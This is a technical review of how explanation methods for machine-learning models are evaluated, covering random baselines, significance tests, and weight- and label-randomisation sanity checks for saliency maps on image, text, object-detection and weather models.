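In language models, replacing words instead of deleting them can reverse the result. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, attention beat 86% of random sets when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the words outside each set, but only 43% when they replaced those words. For the same model on long film reviews, switching from deletion to replacement raised the win rate from 71% to 92%. The switch moved results across the 55% line in five of the 28 attention settings. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating a large gap between them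 as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between the methods is better evidence, but they can share a bias, since both leave the model with unnatural text.

### Where LIME and SHAP clearly beat random

Some explainers beat random removal by a wide margin. In an ImageNet test in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the model's output, had an insertion score two to four times as high as a random explainer's in all four comparisons. But gradient times input and Occlusion each scored lower than the random explainer in three of the four.

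Delaunay found similarly large gaps for text, using Tev1-0.8B, a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The table shows average comprehensiveness on 100 inputs from two tasks, e-SNLI and sorting invented emergency-room notes by urgency. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP based on LIME's regression, and S1-SHAP applies it to log-odds instead of probabilities. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time.

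| Explainer | e-SNLI, words deleted | e-SNLI, placeholder | Emergency notes, words deleted | Emergency notes, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.433 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.446 | 0.400 |

With deletion, LIME and both SHAP methods scored more than three times as high as random on e-SNLI and about eight times as high on the emergency notes. They also beat random on the other scores. On the emergency notes, the model gave its answer a higher probability when given only the words that KernelSHAP or S1-SHAP selected than when given the whole note, presumably because the rest of the note contained distractions.

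Replacing the words with a mask placeholder narrowed the gap between the explainers and random removal. On e-SNLI, random removal rose from 0.195 to 0.297 while KernelSHAP fell from 0.658 to 0.584, which cut the difference from 0.46 to 0.29. The model had probably not seen the placeholder in training, so inserting it anywhere does some damage and raises the score of random removal. The better explainers still score well above it.

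These results are consistent with ICE, which mostly tested attention and gradients. LIME and SHAP build their explanations by removing words and recording the model's output. Comprehensiveness also removes words to score an explanation, which gives LIME and SHAP an advantage. A high score shows that they predict how this model reacts to missing words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model processes intact text.

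Short inputs may help these explainers too, not only random ones. Delaunay's SHAP methods try up to 512 combinations of words, which covers every combination for a nine-word text but only a tiny fraction for a long review. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on BERT, LIME beat random sets significantly on 11% of the short film-review excerpts, and the other three explainers did so on none. On the long reviews, LIME did so on none, while gradients did so on 57%.

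## How many examples and random draws a comparison needs

An explainer that only guesses will score above the chance level about half the time. Whether luck could explain a given lead depends mostly on the number of examples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes significance tests against random or naive explanations as a common strategy and lists 15 papers under that heading.

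### Testing a score against chance

Suppose a benchmark has 30 examples with two candidates each, one of them correct. A random explainer gets 15 right on average. The p-value of a real explainer's score is the probability that a random one would do at least as well. With N examples, a chance level of c and s correct answers, it is

p = Σ C(N,j) × cʲ × (1−c)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = s to j = N

The p-value is about 0.10 for 19 correct answers and about 0.05 for 20, so one more correct answer is enough that many researchers would call the result significant.

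The standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(c(1−c)/N), where c is the probability of guessing an example correctly and N is the number of examples. When c is 0.5, this is 9 percentage points for 30 examples and 3 points for 300. A guesser could plausibly get 19 out of 30 right, but would get 190 or more out of 300 only a few times in a million.

Small benchmarks can also miss good explainers. An explainer that is right 70% of the time would get at least 20 out of 30 answers correct in only 73% of such benchmarks. Adding candidates helps. With 50 candidates per example, a raw score of just 10%, or three correct answers out of 30, gives a p-value of 0.02.

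The formula assumes that every example has the same chance level and that the examples are independent. If the candidate sets vary in size, simulating a random guesser on the actual sets is easier. If many examples are near-copies, such as frames from one video, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples.

### Comparing two explainers on the same examples

Two explainers are usually evaluated on the same examples, so a test should compare their results example by example. Suppose explainer A is right on 70 of 100 examples and explainer B on 60. Only the examples where exactly one of them is right help show which is better. If A alone is right on 12 and B alone on 2, two equally good explainers would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. If A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20, they would do so about 20% of the time. The totals are the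 same in both cases, so readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only totals.

For graded scores, the usual choices are a paired t-test on the differences or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs of the differences and the order of their sizes. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) used the Wilcoxon test and found that XRAI, an explainer that scores whole image regions, beat LIME with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the effect size was only 0.039. A tiny p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. The same tests found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients (p = 0.156), which doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

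The share of images on which one explainer beats the other is easier to interpret, and it also makes it easier to choose the number of images. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reports this share for pairs of explainers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, a benchmark needs about 50 images if the better explainer wins on 70% of them, 200 if it wins on 60%, and 800 if it wins on 55%.

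### The best of many worthless explainers

Suppose 20 explainers guess independently on the 30 two-candidate examples. Each has a 5% chance of getting 20 or more right, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The best of the 20 would score about 67% on average. With 300 examples it would score about 55%, and with 3,000 about 52%. A leaderboard that shows only the winner on a small benchmark can therefore look impressive even when none of the entries works. Real explainers often resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller.

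The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 explainers the threshold becomes 0.0025, and an explainer needs 24 correct answers out of 30, up from 20. The Holm version gives the same protection but is less strict after the first significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied it across datasets, models and explainers, with 600 explanations in each group, and also reported effect sizes.

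Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if they cover everything that was tried. An explainer tested with five scores and four replacement values has had 20 chances to look good, even if the paper reports only one. Choosing the winner on half of the examples and testing it on the other half avoids the problem but leaves fewer examples for the test.

### The random explainer's own spread

A random explainer's score changes from run to run. On the 30 two-candidate examples, the score has a standard deviation of 9 points across runs. Averaging 100 runs reduces the uncertainty of the mean to 0.9 points, because that uncertainty is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.

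A real explainer's lead over chance has to be compared with the 9-point standard deviation of single random runs, because extra random draws estimate the chance level more precisely but do not add examples. An explainer with 17 correct answers is more than seven standard errors, of 0.9 points each, above the average of 100 random runs, yet a single random run does at least as well 29% of the time.

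Estimating how often a random explainer does exceptionally well takes more draws than estimating its mean score. If the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so estimates of 0.03 and 0.07 are both common. The standard deviation falls to 0.007 with 1,000 draws and 0.002 with 10,000. With 100 draws, the randomisation p-value used for word sets also can't fall below 1/101, so it can't meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. When the candidate set is small, random draws are unnecessary. Five candidates have only 120 rankings, and scoring all of them gives the exact distribution for that example.

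One random draw per example can be enough when a comparison covers many examples. Gevaert and colleagues gave each of 256 images one random map and compared every explainer with it in a paired test. Chance variation between draws largely averages out over that many images, but the comparison for any single image would be close to meaningless.

The feature-selection study *Worse than Random* compared eight methods with a distribution of random results, which it built by running random selection 100 times on each of 23 datasets. It expressed each method's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the random mean. When 0.5% to 10% of the features were kept, the best and worst random runs differed by up to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single random run would have been a poor baseline. Over all datasets and measures, the methods scored more than two standard deviations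 below the random mean in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. No method was significantly better than random across all the datasets.

Guessing would have put only about 2% of cases on each side, so the methods were not equivalent to it. They helped on some datasets and hurt on others, particularly on images. The paper suggests that some methods picked many neighbouring pixels with the same information, while randomly chosen pixels were spread over the whole picture.

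The number of standard deviations can also exaggerate a difference. When the random runs barely vary, a trivial loss of accuracy can amount to five standard deviations. Some of the datasets also have fewer than 100 instances, and all 100 runs used the same data, so their spread doesn't reflect how much the result would change with a different sample of patients or photographs.

### Scoring an explanation against its reverse

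Two explanations can have the same removal-based score even though one is better than nearly every alternative for its input and the other is only average. Subtracting the score of a random ranking helps tell them apart, but using a single random ranking adds random noise to the result.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) instead subtracts the score of the reversed ranking, in which the feature that the explainer put first goes last. If reversing the order makes the score much worse, the original order probably mattered, but if the score barely changes, most other orders would probably have done about as well. Like a comparison with one random ranking, this needs only two evaluations.

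The method was checked on two tabular datasets small enough to try every ranking, 362,880 for nine features and 3,628,800 for ten. On the ten-feature data, the difference from the reversed ranking put 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original score. Matching that with random rankings took more than six draws per explanation.

The advantage was smaller on large inputs. On ImageNet photographs, Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings, was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than with a single random ranking when the features were 32-by-32-pixel patches, but only 0.02 to 0.04 higher when they were individual pixels. There was almost no gain for a faithfulness score that is unstable from run to run.

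Much of the reversed ranking's advantage disappears if the random rankings are drawn once per input and reused for every explainer. The same number is then subtracted from every explainer's score on that input, which doesn't change their order. The reversed ranking is most useful when each evaluation takes a lot of computation and there is only one explanation to judge. Even then it gives no p-value, so it can't replace random draws in a significance test.

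### When the ranking changes from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested whether removal-based scores rank explainers the same way on different images. They scored four explainers and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, using a network that classifies them with 86% accuracy. The first score is the average drop in the network's output as up to 100 pixels are replaced, starting with the most important. The second is the same but starts with the least important. The third is the correlation between each pixel's importance and the drop in output when that pixel alone is replaced.

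Their measure of consistency is Krippendorff's α, which comes from research on whether human raters agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the explainers have the same ranking on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Score | Pixels set to the average colour, edge detector included | Average colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
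|---|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom across images. Including an obviously bad explainer can make a score look more reliable than it is at telling good explainers apart.

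Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how explainers will do on future images. This is true for any single image, but not necessarily for the average over many. They averaged over 10,000 images, so their confidence intervals were very narrow and even a small difference could be established. A low α means that the explainer with the better average will often score worse on a particular image, and that a benchmark of 30 images could easily rank a different explainer first.

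Other disagreements come from differences in what the scores measure, so they would remain with any number of images. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a method that passes relevance back through the network) had the best scores, and gradient times input had the worst. When the most important pixels were replaced first, the order reversed. This is partly because the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and present their results as an illustration, not a general law.

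Later studies suggest that some scores rank methods much more consistently across examples than others. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates explanations of why a prediction is uncertain. Two versions of one score ranked the methods similarly from example to example, with average rank correlations of about 0.8 or more on both an 11-feature wine dataset and MNIST. Another score had a correlation near zero on MNIST. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, the explainers did not differ significantly on two faithfulness scores, and neither score correlated with the other faithfulness scores.

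### Whether results from small inputs carry over

Many researchers test explainers on small images because this takes little compute. Gevaert and colleagues checked how well the results carry over to larger images, using eight datasets with images from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels. They compared DeepLIFT, which distributes the change from a baseline input over the features in one backward pass, with DeepSHAP, which averages this over many baseline inputs and takes much more compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most scores. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score, so testing only on MNIST would have led to the wrong choice for ImageNet.

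Factors other than image size could also explain the differences. The networks ranged from a small one for MNIST to an 18-layer one for ImageNet. Results also varied between datasets with images of the same size. Most explainers beat the random baseline on nearly every score for MNIST, but several did much worse on FashionMNIST, whose pictures of clothing are also 28 by 28 pixels.

Some scores count how many features must be removed before the prediction flips. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that in tabular datasets with few features and two classes, the prediction may never flip, whichever features are removed, so every explainer would get the same score.

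Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) report more optimistic results in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They used 20 scores to compare 17 explainers and found that rankings typically held across datasets and network designs within one type of input, but not between photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). For example, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked much better for faithfulness on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions, than on photographs.

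The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues expect rankings to transfer only between datasets with similar dimensions and characteristics, and moving from MNIST to ImageNet changes both. They also compared overall rankings, which can stay much the same when two closely related methods swap ranks. A small benchmark can probably identify an explainer that fails badly, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two good ones on larger inputs.

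### Keeping the benefits of small benchmarks

Small benchmarks are still worth having because large ones take more time and hardware than many students and researchers have, as Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis (2021) argue in *SVEA*. Their benchmark uses signals of 40 points, each containing a 12-point pattern that represents a digit, and a network with only 13,960 parameters. The explainer chooses a 12-point window from each signal, and a linear classifier then learns to recognise the digits from these windows alone. Training it takes about 18 seconds on an ordinary processor.

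The linear classifier was right 29.7% of the time on the full signals, 32.7% with windows chosen by gradients, 65.1% with Integrated Gradients and 66.4% with RISE. The test set has 1,000 signals, so the gap between the top two is 13 signals, less than one standard error if the results were independent. A paired test might still find a difference. The results table doesn't include random windows as a baseline. Centring the window on the signal's highest point would be a stronger baseline that also ignores the network. Running both would take minutes and show how much of the improvement requires the network.

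Sattarzadeh and colleagues warn that results may change at larger scales. RISE ranked first on their benchmark, but it is very slow on real images and tends to spread importance over the whole image.

Small synthetic benchmarks also let their designers control which features matter, and hand-built models such as those in *XAI-Units* come with exact answers. Designers can keep both advantages and still make the answers hard to guess.

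The most useful change is to add plausible wrong candidates, which look like the correct one except that the model ignores them. Columns of obvious noise are not enough, because an uninformed rule can exclude them. One way to get plausible candidates is to build several models for the same inputs, each relying on a different feature, so that an uninformed explainer can't tell the models apart.

The benchmark should also report results separately for each size of candidate set, and publish its chance level and every explainer's score on every example. Other researchers can then run paired tests without repeating the experiment.

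### A worked comparison

Suppose explainers A and B each name three candidates per example, and an example counts as a hit if the correct candidate is among the three. One domain has 5 candidates per example and the other has 50, with 100 examples in each. The chance level is 60% in the first domain and 6% in the second.

| | 5 candidates | 50 candidates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 84% | 40% | 62% |
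| B, raw score | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| A, chance-corrected | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| B, chance-corrected | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

B has a better raw average than A, but correcting the scores reverses their ranking. B also appears to work best with few candidates in the raw scores, but the opposite appears true after correction.

The averages disagree because the correction divides by 0.40 in the small domain and by 0.94 in the large one. A's lead of 12 points with 5 candidates becomes 0.30, while B's lead of 16 points with 50 candidates becomes 0.17. The division enlarges the sampling error in the same proportion, so it doesn't make A's lead more certain.

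Suppose that with 5 candidates, A alone is right on 18 examples and B alone on 6 (p = 0.02), while with 50 candidates, A alone is right on 8 and B alone on 24 (p = 0.007). Both differences are probably real, and the correction doesn't change either p-value because it rescales A and B equally within a domain. The differences between the averages are much less certain. B's raw lead is 2 points with a standard error of 3.6, and A's corrected lead is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.07. The data support choosing A for problems with 5 candidates and B for problems with 50, but not calling either the better explainer overall.

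## Testing whether explanations change when the model's weights or labels are randomised

An explainer can beat guessing by a statistically significant margin without using the trained model, as the centre rule does in the pointing game. Researchers can test whether an explainer uses the model by destroying what the model has learned and checking whether the explanations change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests. The parameter randomisation test replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The label randomisation test compares the model with a second one trained on shuffled labels.

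### Randomising the weights

To run the parameter randomisation test, a researcher computes saliency maps for some images, replaces some or all of the network's weights with random values, and computes the maps again. If the new maps match the old ones, the explainer doesn't depend on the weights that changed.

Adebayo and colleagues used three versions of this test. In the first, they randomised all the weights at once, which leaves an untrained network with the same architecture. In the second, the cascading version, they randomised one more layer at each step, from the output layer towards the input, and recomputed the maps each time. In the third, they randomised a single layer and kept all the others as trained, which shows which layers the maps depend on. The maps should depend even on the output layer, because it turns the signals from the layers below into a prediction.

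For photographs, they used Inception v3, whose top five guesses include the right answer for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. Its cascade had 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and repeating the test with uniformly distributed weights gave the same findings.

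### Measuring how much the maps change

The comparison used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with absolute values | The order of the pixels by size of score, ignoring plus and minus signs |
| Spearman correlation without absolute values | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Structural similarity index (SSIM) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps |
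| Histograms of gradients | The directions of the edges in each part of the two maps |

All four measures equal 1 for identical maps. To see what unrelated maps would score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of 50 ImageNet photographs with noise, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero. However, two maps of the same photograph can resemble each other because both contain traces of the photograph, so zero isn't necessarily the right reference for them.

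### What changed and what did not

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, but maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still looked similar to the originals. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Similarity also stayed high when measured by SSIM, histograms or the Spearman correlation of absolute values. But the Spearman correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because the signs had changed. On that measure, both methods were as sensitive to the weights as plain gradients.

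Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did much worse. Their maps hardly changed, whichever layers were randomised. For one of the X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained and randomised networks were almost indistinguishable.

Part of this result came from a programming error. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, although they should differ wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug that had kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers were randomised. The corrected results show that randomising the layers nearest the input distorts Guided Backpropagation maps. Randomising the later layers still doesn't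 change them, and even a fully random network produces a map that closely resembles the input image.

The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which may be why small windows of two different maps look alike. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from all their evidence that Grad-CAM passes, but they could have concluded the opposite if they had used only SSIM.

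### Shuffling the labels

For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared this network's maps for a set of test images with those from a network trained on the true labels.

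Suppose a model is trained to diagnose disease from CT scans. If an explanation of its output stayed the same when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses instead, that explanation could not explain anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

They ran the label test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table compares its results with those of the weight test, after the correction to Guided Backpropagation.

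| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the input's shape remained | Signs changed, but the input's shape remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | Little change until the early layers were random | Map changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores |

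An analyst who saw only the Integrated Gradients map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily mistake it for an explanation of how the network recognises a digit.

The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test because the network trained on random labels has also learned something. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that a network may use the same features to memorise an image as to classify it. In that case, even a faithful explainer could produce similar maps for both networks. Researchers also disagree about the weight test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the original tasks confounded the results.

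### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model, on the same photographs. Some of the maps closely resembled the edge detector's output. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, and these also changed least in the randomisation tests.

They warn that such maps invite confirmation bias. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline, although an edge detector would draw the same outline without using the network at all.

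An explainer whose maps look like an edge detector's output may still be correct, because image classifiers do use edges. One reviewer also found the resemblance only partial, since some maps highlighted many areas without edges. The resemblance is more of a concern when the map also stays the same after the model's weights change.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves its shape

A linear model shows why Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the shape of a digit even when the weights are random. The model multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so the gradient for each pixel is wᵢ. When the weights are random, the gradient map is random noise. Gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ, and so does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline input. Black pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever their weights.

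Suppose an image has 80 black pixels (value 0) and 20 white pixels (value 1), and two linear models have unrelated random weights. Both gradient-times-input maps are zero at the 80 black pixels. The Spearman correlation between the maps averages 0.98 when their absolute values are compared and zero when the signs are kept. The correlation of 0.98 is mostly due to the shared black pixels, and only the signed correlation reflects the fact that the models' weights are unrelated.

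Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the input dominates explanations that multiply it by the gradient. Without using a network, they multiplied the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of the gradients and compared the results. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image was black. One reviewer thought the underlying problem was that these methods treat zero as special. A black pixel in MNIST means there is no pen stroke, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other.

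### Why a convolutional layer highlights edges

Plain gradients can also show the outline of an object without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights, adds up the products and sets a negative sum to zero. Its output l is the total over all positions. The gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

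∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ × wₖₘ, summed over k and m from −1 to 1

where w is the filter and a is 1 at positions where the filter's sum is positive and 0 elsewhere.

In an area of uniform brightness, a has the same value at all nine positions. The gradient is therefore the same for every pixel in the area, either zero or the sum of the nine weights. Next to an edge, a can be 1 at some positions and 0 at others. The gradient then differs from that of the uniform area, which makes the edge visible in the map. Both random and trained filters produce this effect.

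A reviewer objected that the edges may be a correct explanation here, since this kind of network essentially detects edges and adds them up. The analysis also covers just one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle might apply to deeper networks.

### Why Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, the Guided Backpropagation map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

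The proof works patch by patch, where a patch is the small area of the image that a filter covers at one position. Each filter that responds positively to a patch adds a copy of itself to the map there, multiplied by its output-layer weight. For plain gradients, these weights are negative as often as positive, so the copies largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights, so the remaining copies add up.

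The random filters that respond positively to a patch have an average that points in the same direction as the patch. If the patch and the filters are pictured as arrows, these are the filters that point less than 90 degrees away from the patch. A filter is equally likely to lean to one side of the patch or to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel in the average.

Nie and colleagues estimate that an accurate reconstruction of the image needs at most a few thousand filters when each covers only 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network needs many more, because each unit covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller input image, the reconstructed image was less clear than with 64 convolutional filters.

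The theory also helps to explain the behaviour of deconvolution, which did about as well as the centre rule on the PASCAL VOC photographs. In a simple random network, deconvolution produces noise, but if the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, it reconstructs the image much as Guided Backpropagation does.

Trained networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, so Nie and colleagues rely on an approximation and experiments for these networks. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map reconstructs only part of the image. In the image classifier VGG-16, randomising the fully connected layers near the output hardly affected the map, while randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred it. The map depends on the early layers, which determine which patches get through, and not on the later layers, which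 determine the class. This fits the corrected results of the cascade.

Another experiment used a photograph of a panda, altered very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### Why other methods lose the later layers

Guided Backpropagation is one of several explanation methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule for passing scores back through the network. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. In their tests, DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods whose explanations depended on the later layers.

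Their proof covers a rule that divides each unit's score among the units in the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions to it, ignoring negative ones. Each layer's division multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, the result depends less and less on the starting point.

For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. If all the score starts at the left unit, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it starts at the right unit, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4. If the two starting units stood for "cat" and "dog", the maps for the two classes would be almost identical.

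The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying C by any vector v gives (γᵀv)c, which always points along c. The later layers can then change only the overall size or sign of the scores, and the size does not affect the displayed map because software rescales it first. The theorem requires some conditions on the matrices, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes its score only to nearby units.

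Sixt and colleagues checked the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They passed two unrelated random signals back through the network from a late layer and compared their directions. With most of the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. They also made maps for the correct class and a random class on the same images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest.

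DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it also passes back negative contributions and mixes them with the positive ones. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicted. The proof doesn't apply to every method that failed. For PatternAttribution, a rule designed to separate signal from noise, the evidence is mainly experimental. Guided Backpropagation fails for the reason Nie and colleagues identified. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave Guided Backpropagation as their example of a modified rule that can fail a sanity check.

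High benchmark scores don't rule out this problem. Contrastive Excitation Backprop had the best pointing-game score on three of the four sets of photographs. Its maps differ by class because it changes the rule at the last layer only. According to Sixt and colleagues, the layers below still converge, so with more fully connected layers the maps would again be nearly the same for every class. They also point out that retraining after removal (ROAR) doesn't separate the two groups of methods, since Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than random on it.

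They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because each picture in the standard image datasets shows only one kind of object. An explanation method that can't distinguish cats from dogs still appears to work on a picture that contains only a cat.

### Text classifiers

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on an Inception network for photographs and a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without the usual final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

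On photographs, the usual version's maps still showed the object after several layers had been randomised. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their SSIM was about half as high. On text, the explanations from both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks represent their inputs. BERT turns each token into a long list of numbers that has no visible pattern like the outline of a bird. To get one score per token, the explainer adds up the scores of these numbers, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel.

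The contrast between images and text may also come partly from the measures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for the photographs but cosine similarity, which takes signs into account, for the text. The Spearman correlation for the photographs was close to zero for both versions of Integrated Gradients after they randomised only the last layer. They also averaged over ten examples at most.

They advise comparing explanations with and without the multiplication, which shows how much of a map comes from the input. However, the two versions measure different things, as in the example of the two investments.

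### Object detectors

Object detectors draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them, so an explanation can concern either an object's name or the position of one side of its box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions on three detectors. They randomised the weights in stages, starting from the last layers, and judged the maps for 15 images by eye and with SSIM.

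The results depended more on the detector than on the explainer. All four explainers got the highest score for sensitivity to the weights on EfficientDet-D0, the most recent of the three detectors. The two versions of Guided Backpropagation got the lowest score on Faster R-CNN.

Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same on this detector. A conclusion about an explanation method drawn from one network may therefore not hold for another.

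The Faster R-CNN results also showed a weakness of SSIM. When the model's weights were random, the maps had a checkerboard pattern, which Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute to the way gradients pass through the network. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM remained high because the texture was similar.

The paper is inconsistent about the overall outcome. It says that all the explainers pass the weight test, but concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests. It describes the label test only for a version of SSD, the third detector, trained to find rubbish in underwater sonar images. That test shuffled the class labels and added noise to the positions of the boxes, and none of the explainers failed it.

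### A weather model

Two maps from the same architecture can be similar even when neither network has learned anything, so it helps to compare the explanations of two random networks. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, October 2026) included this comparison in a test of a graph network that forecasts the weather. The network predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the two previous ones, which together contain about 4.8 million values in 166 fields. Each field is one variable, such as the temperature at a certain altitude, at one of the two times.

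They randomised all the weights at once, five times, and made four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Trained model with random model | Whether explanations depend on the learned weights |
| Random model with another random model | How similar explanations are because of the architecture |
| Trained model with raw input | Whether explanations just reproduce the input |
| Random model with raw input | How much they reproduce the input without any training |

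Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson rather than Spearman correlation to compare the maps. Each forecast depends mainly on nearby places, so most of the 4.8 million scores are close to zero in every map. As with the black pixels, these near-zero scores would raise the Spearman correlation without showing real agreement.

The first test used two forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, one of temperature and one of rainfall. The random models' Integrated Gradients maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained model's maps, so training had changed the explanations by more than the variation between random models. Tests on 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 with especially large errors gave the same result, and gradient times input did about as well.

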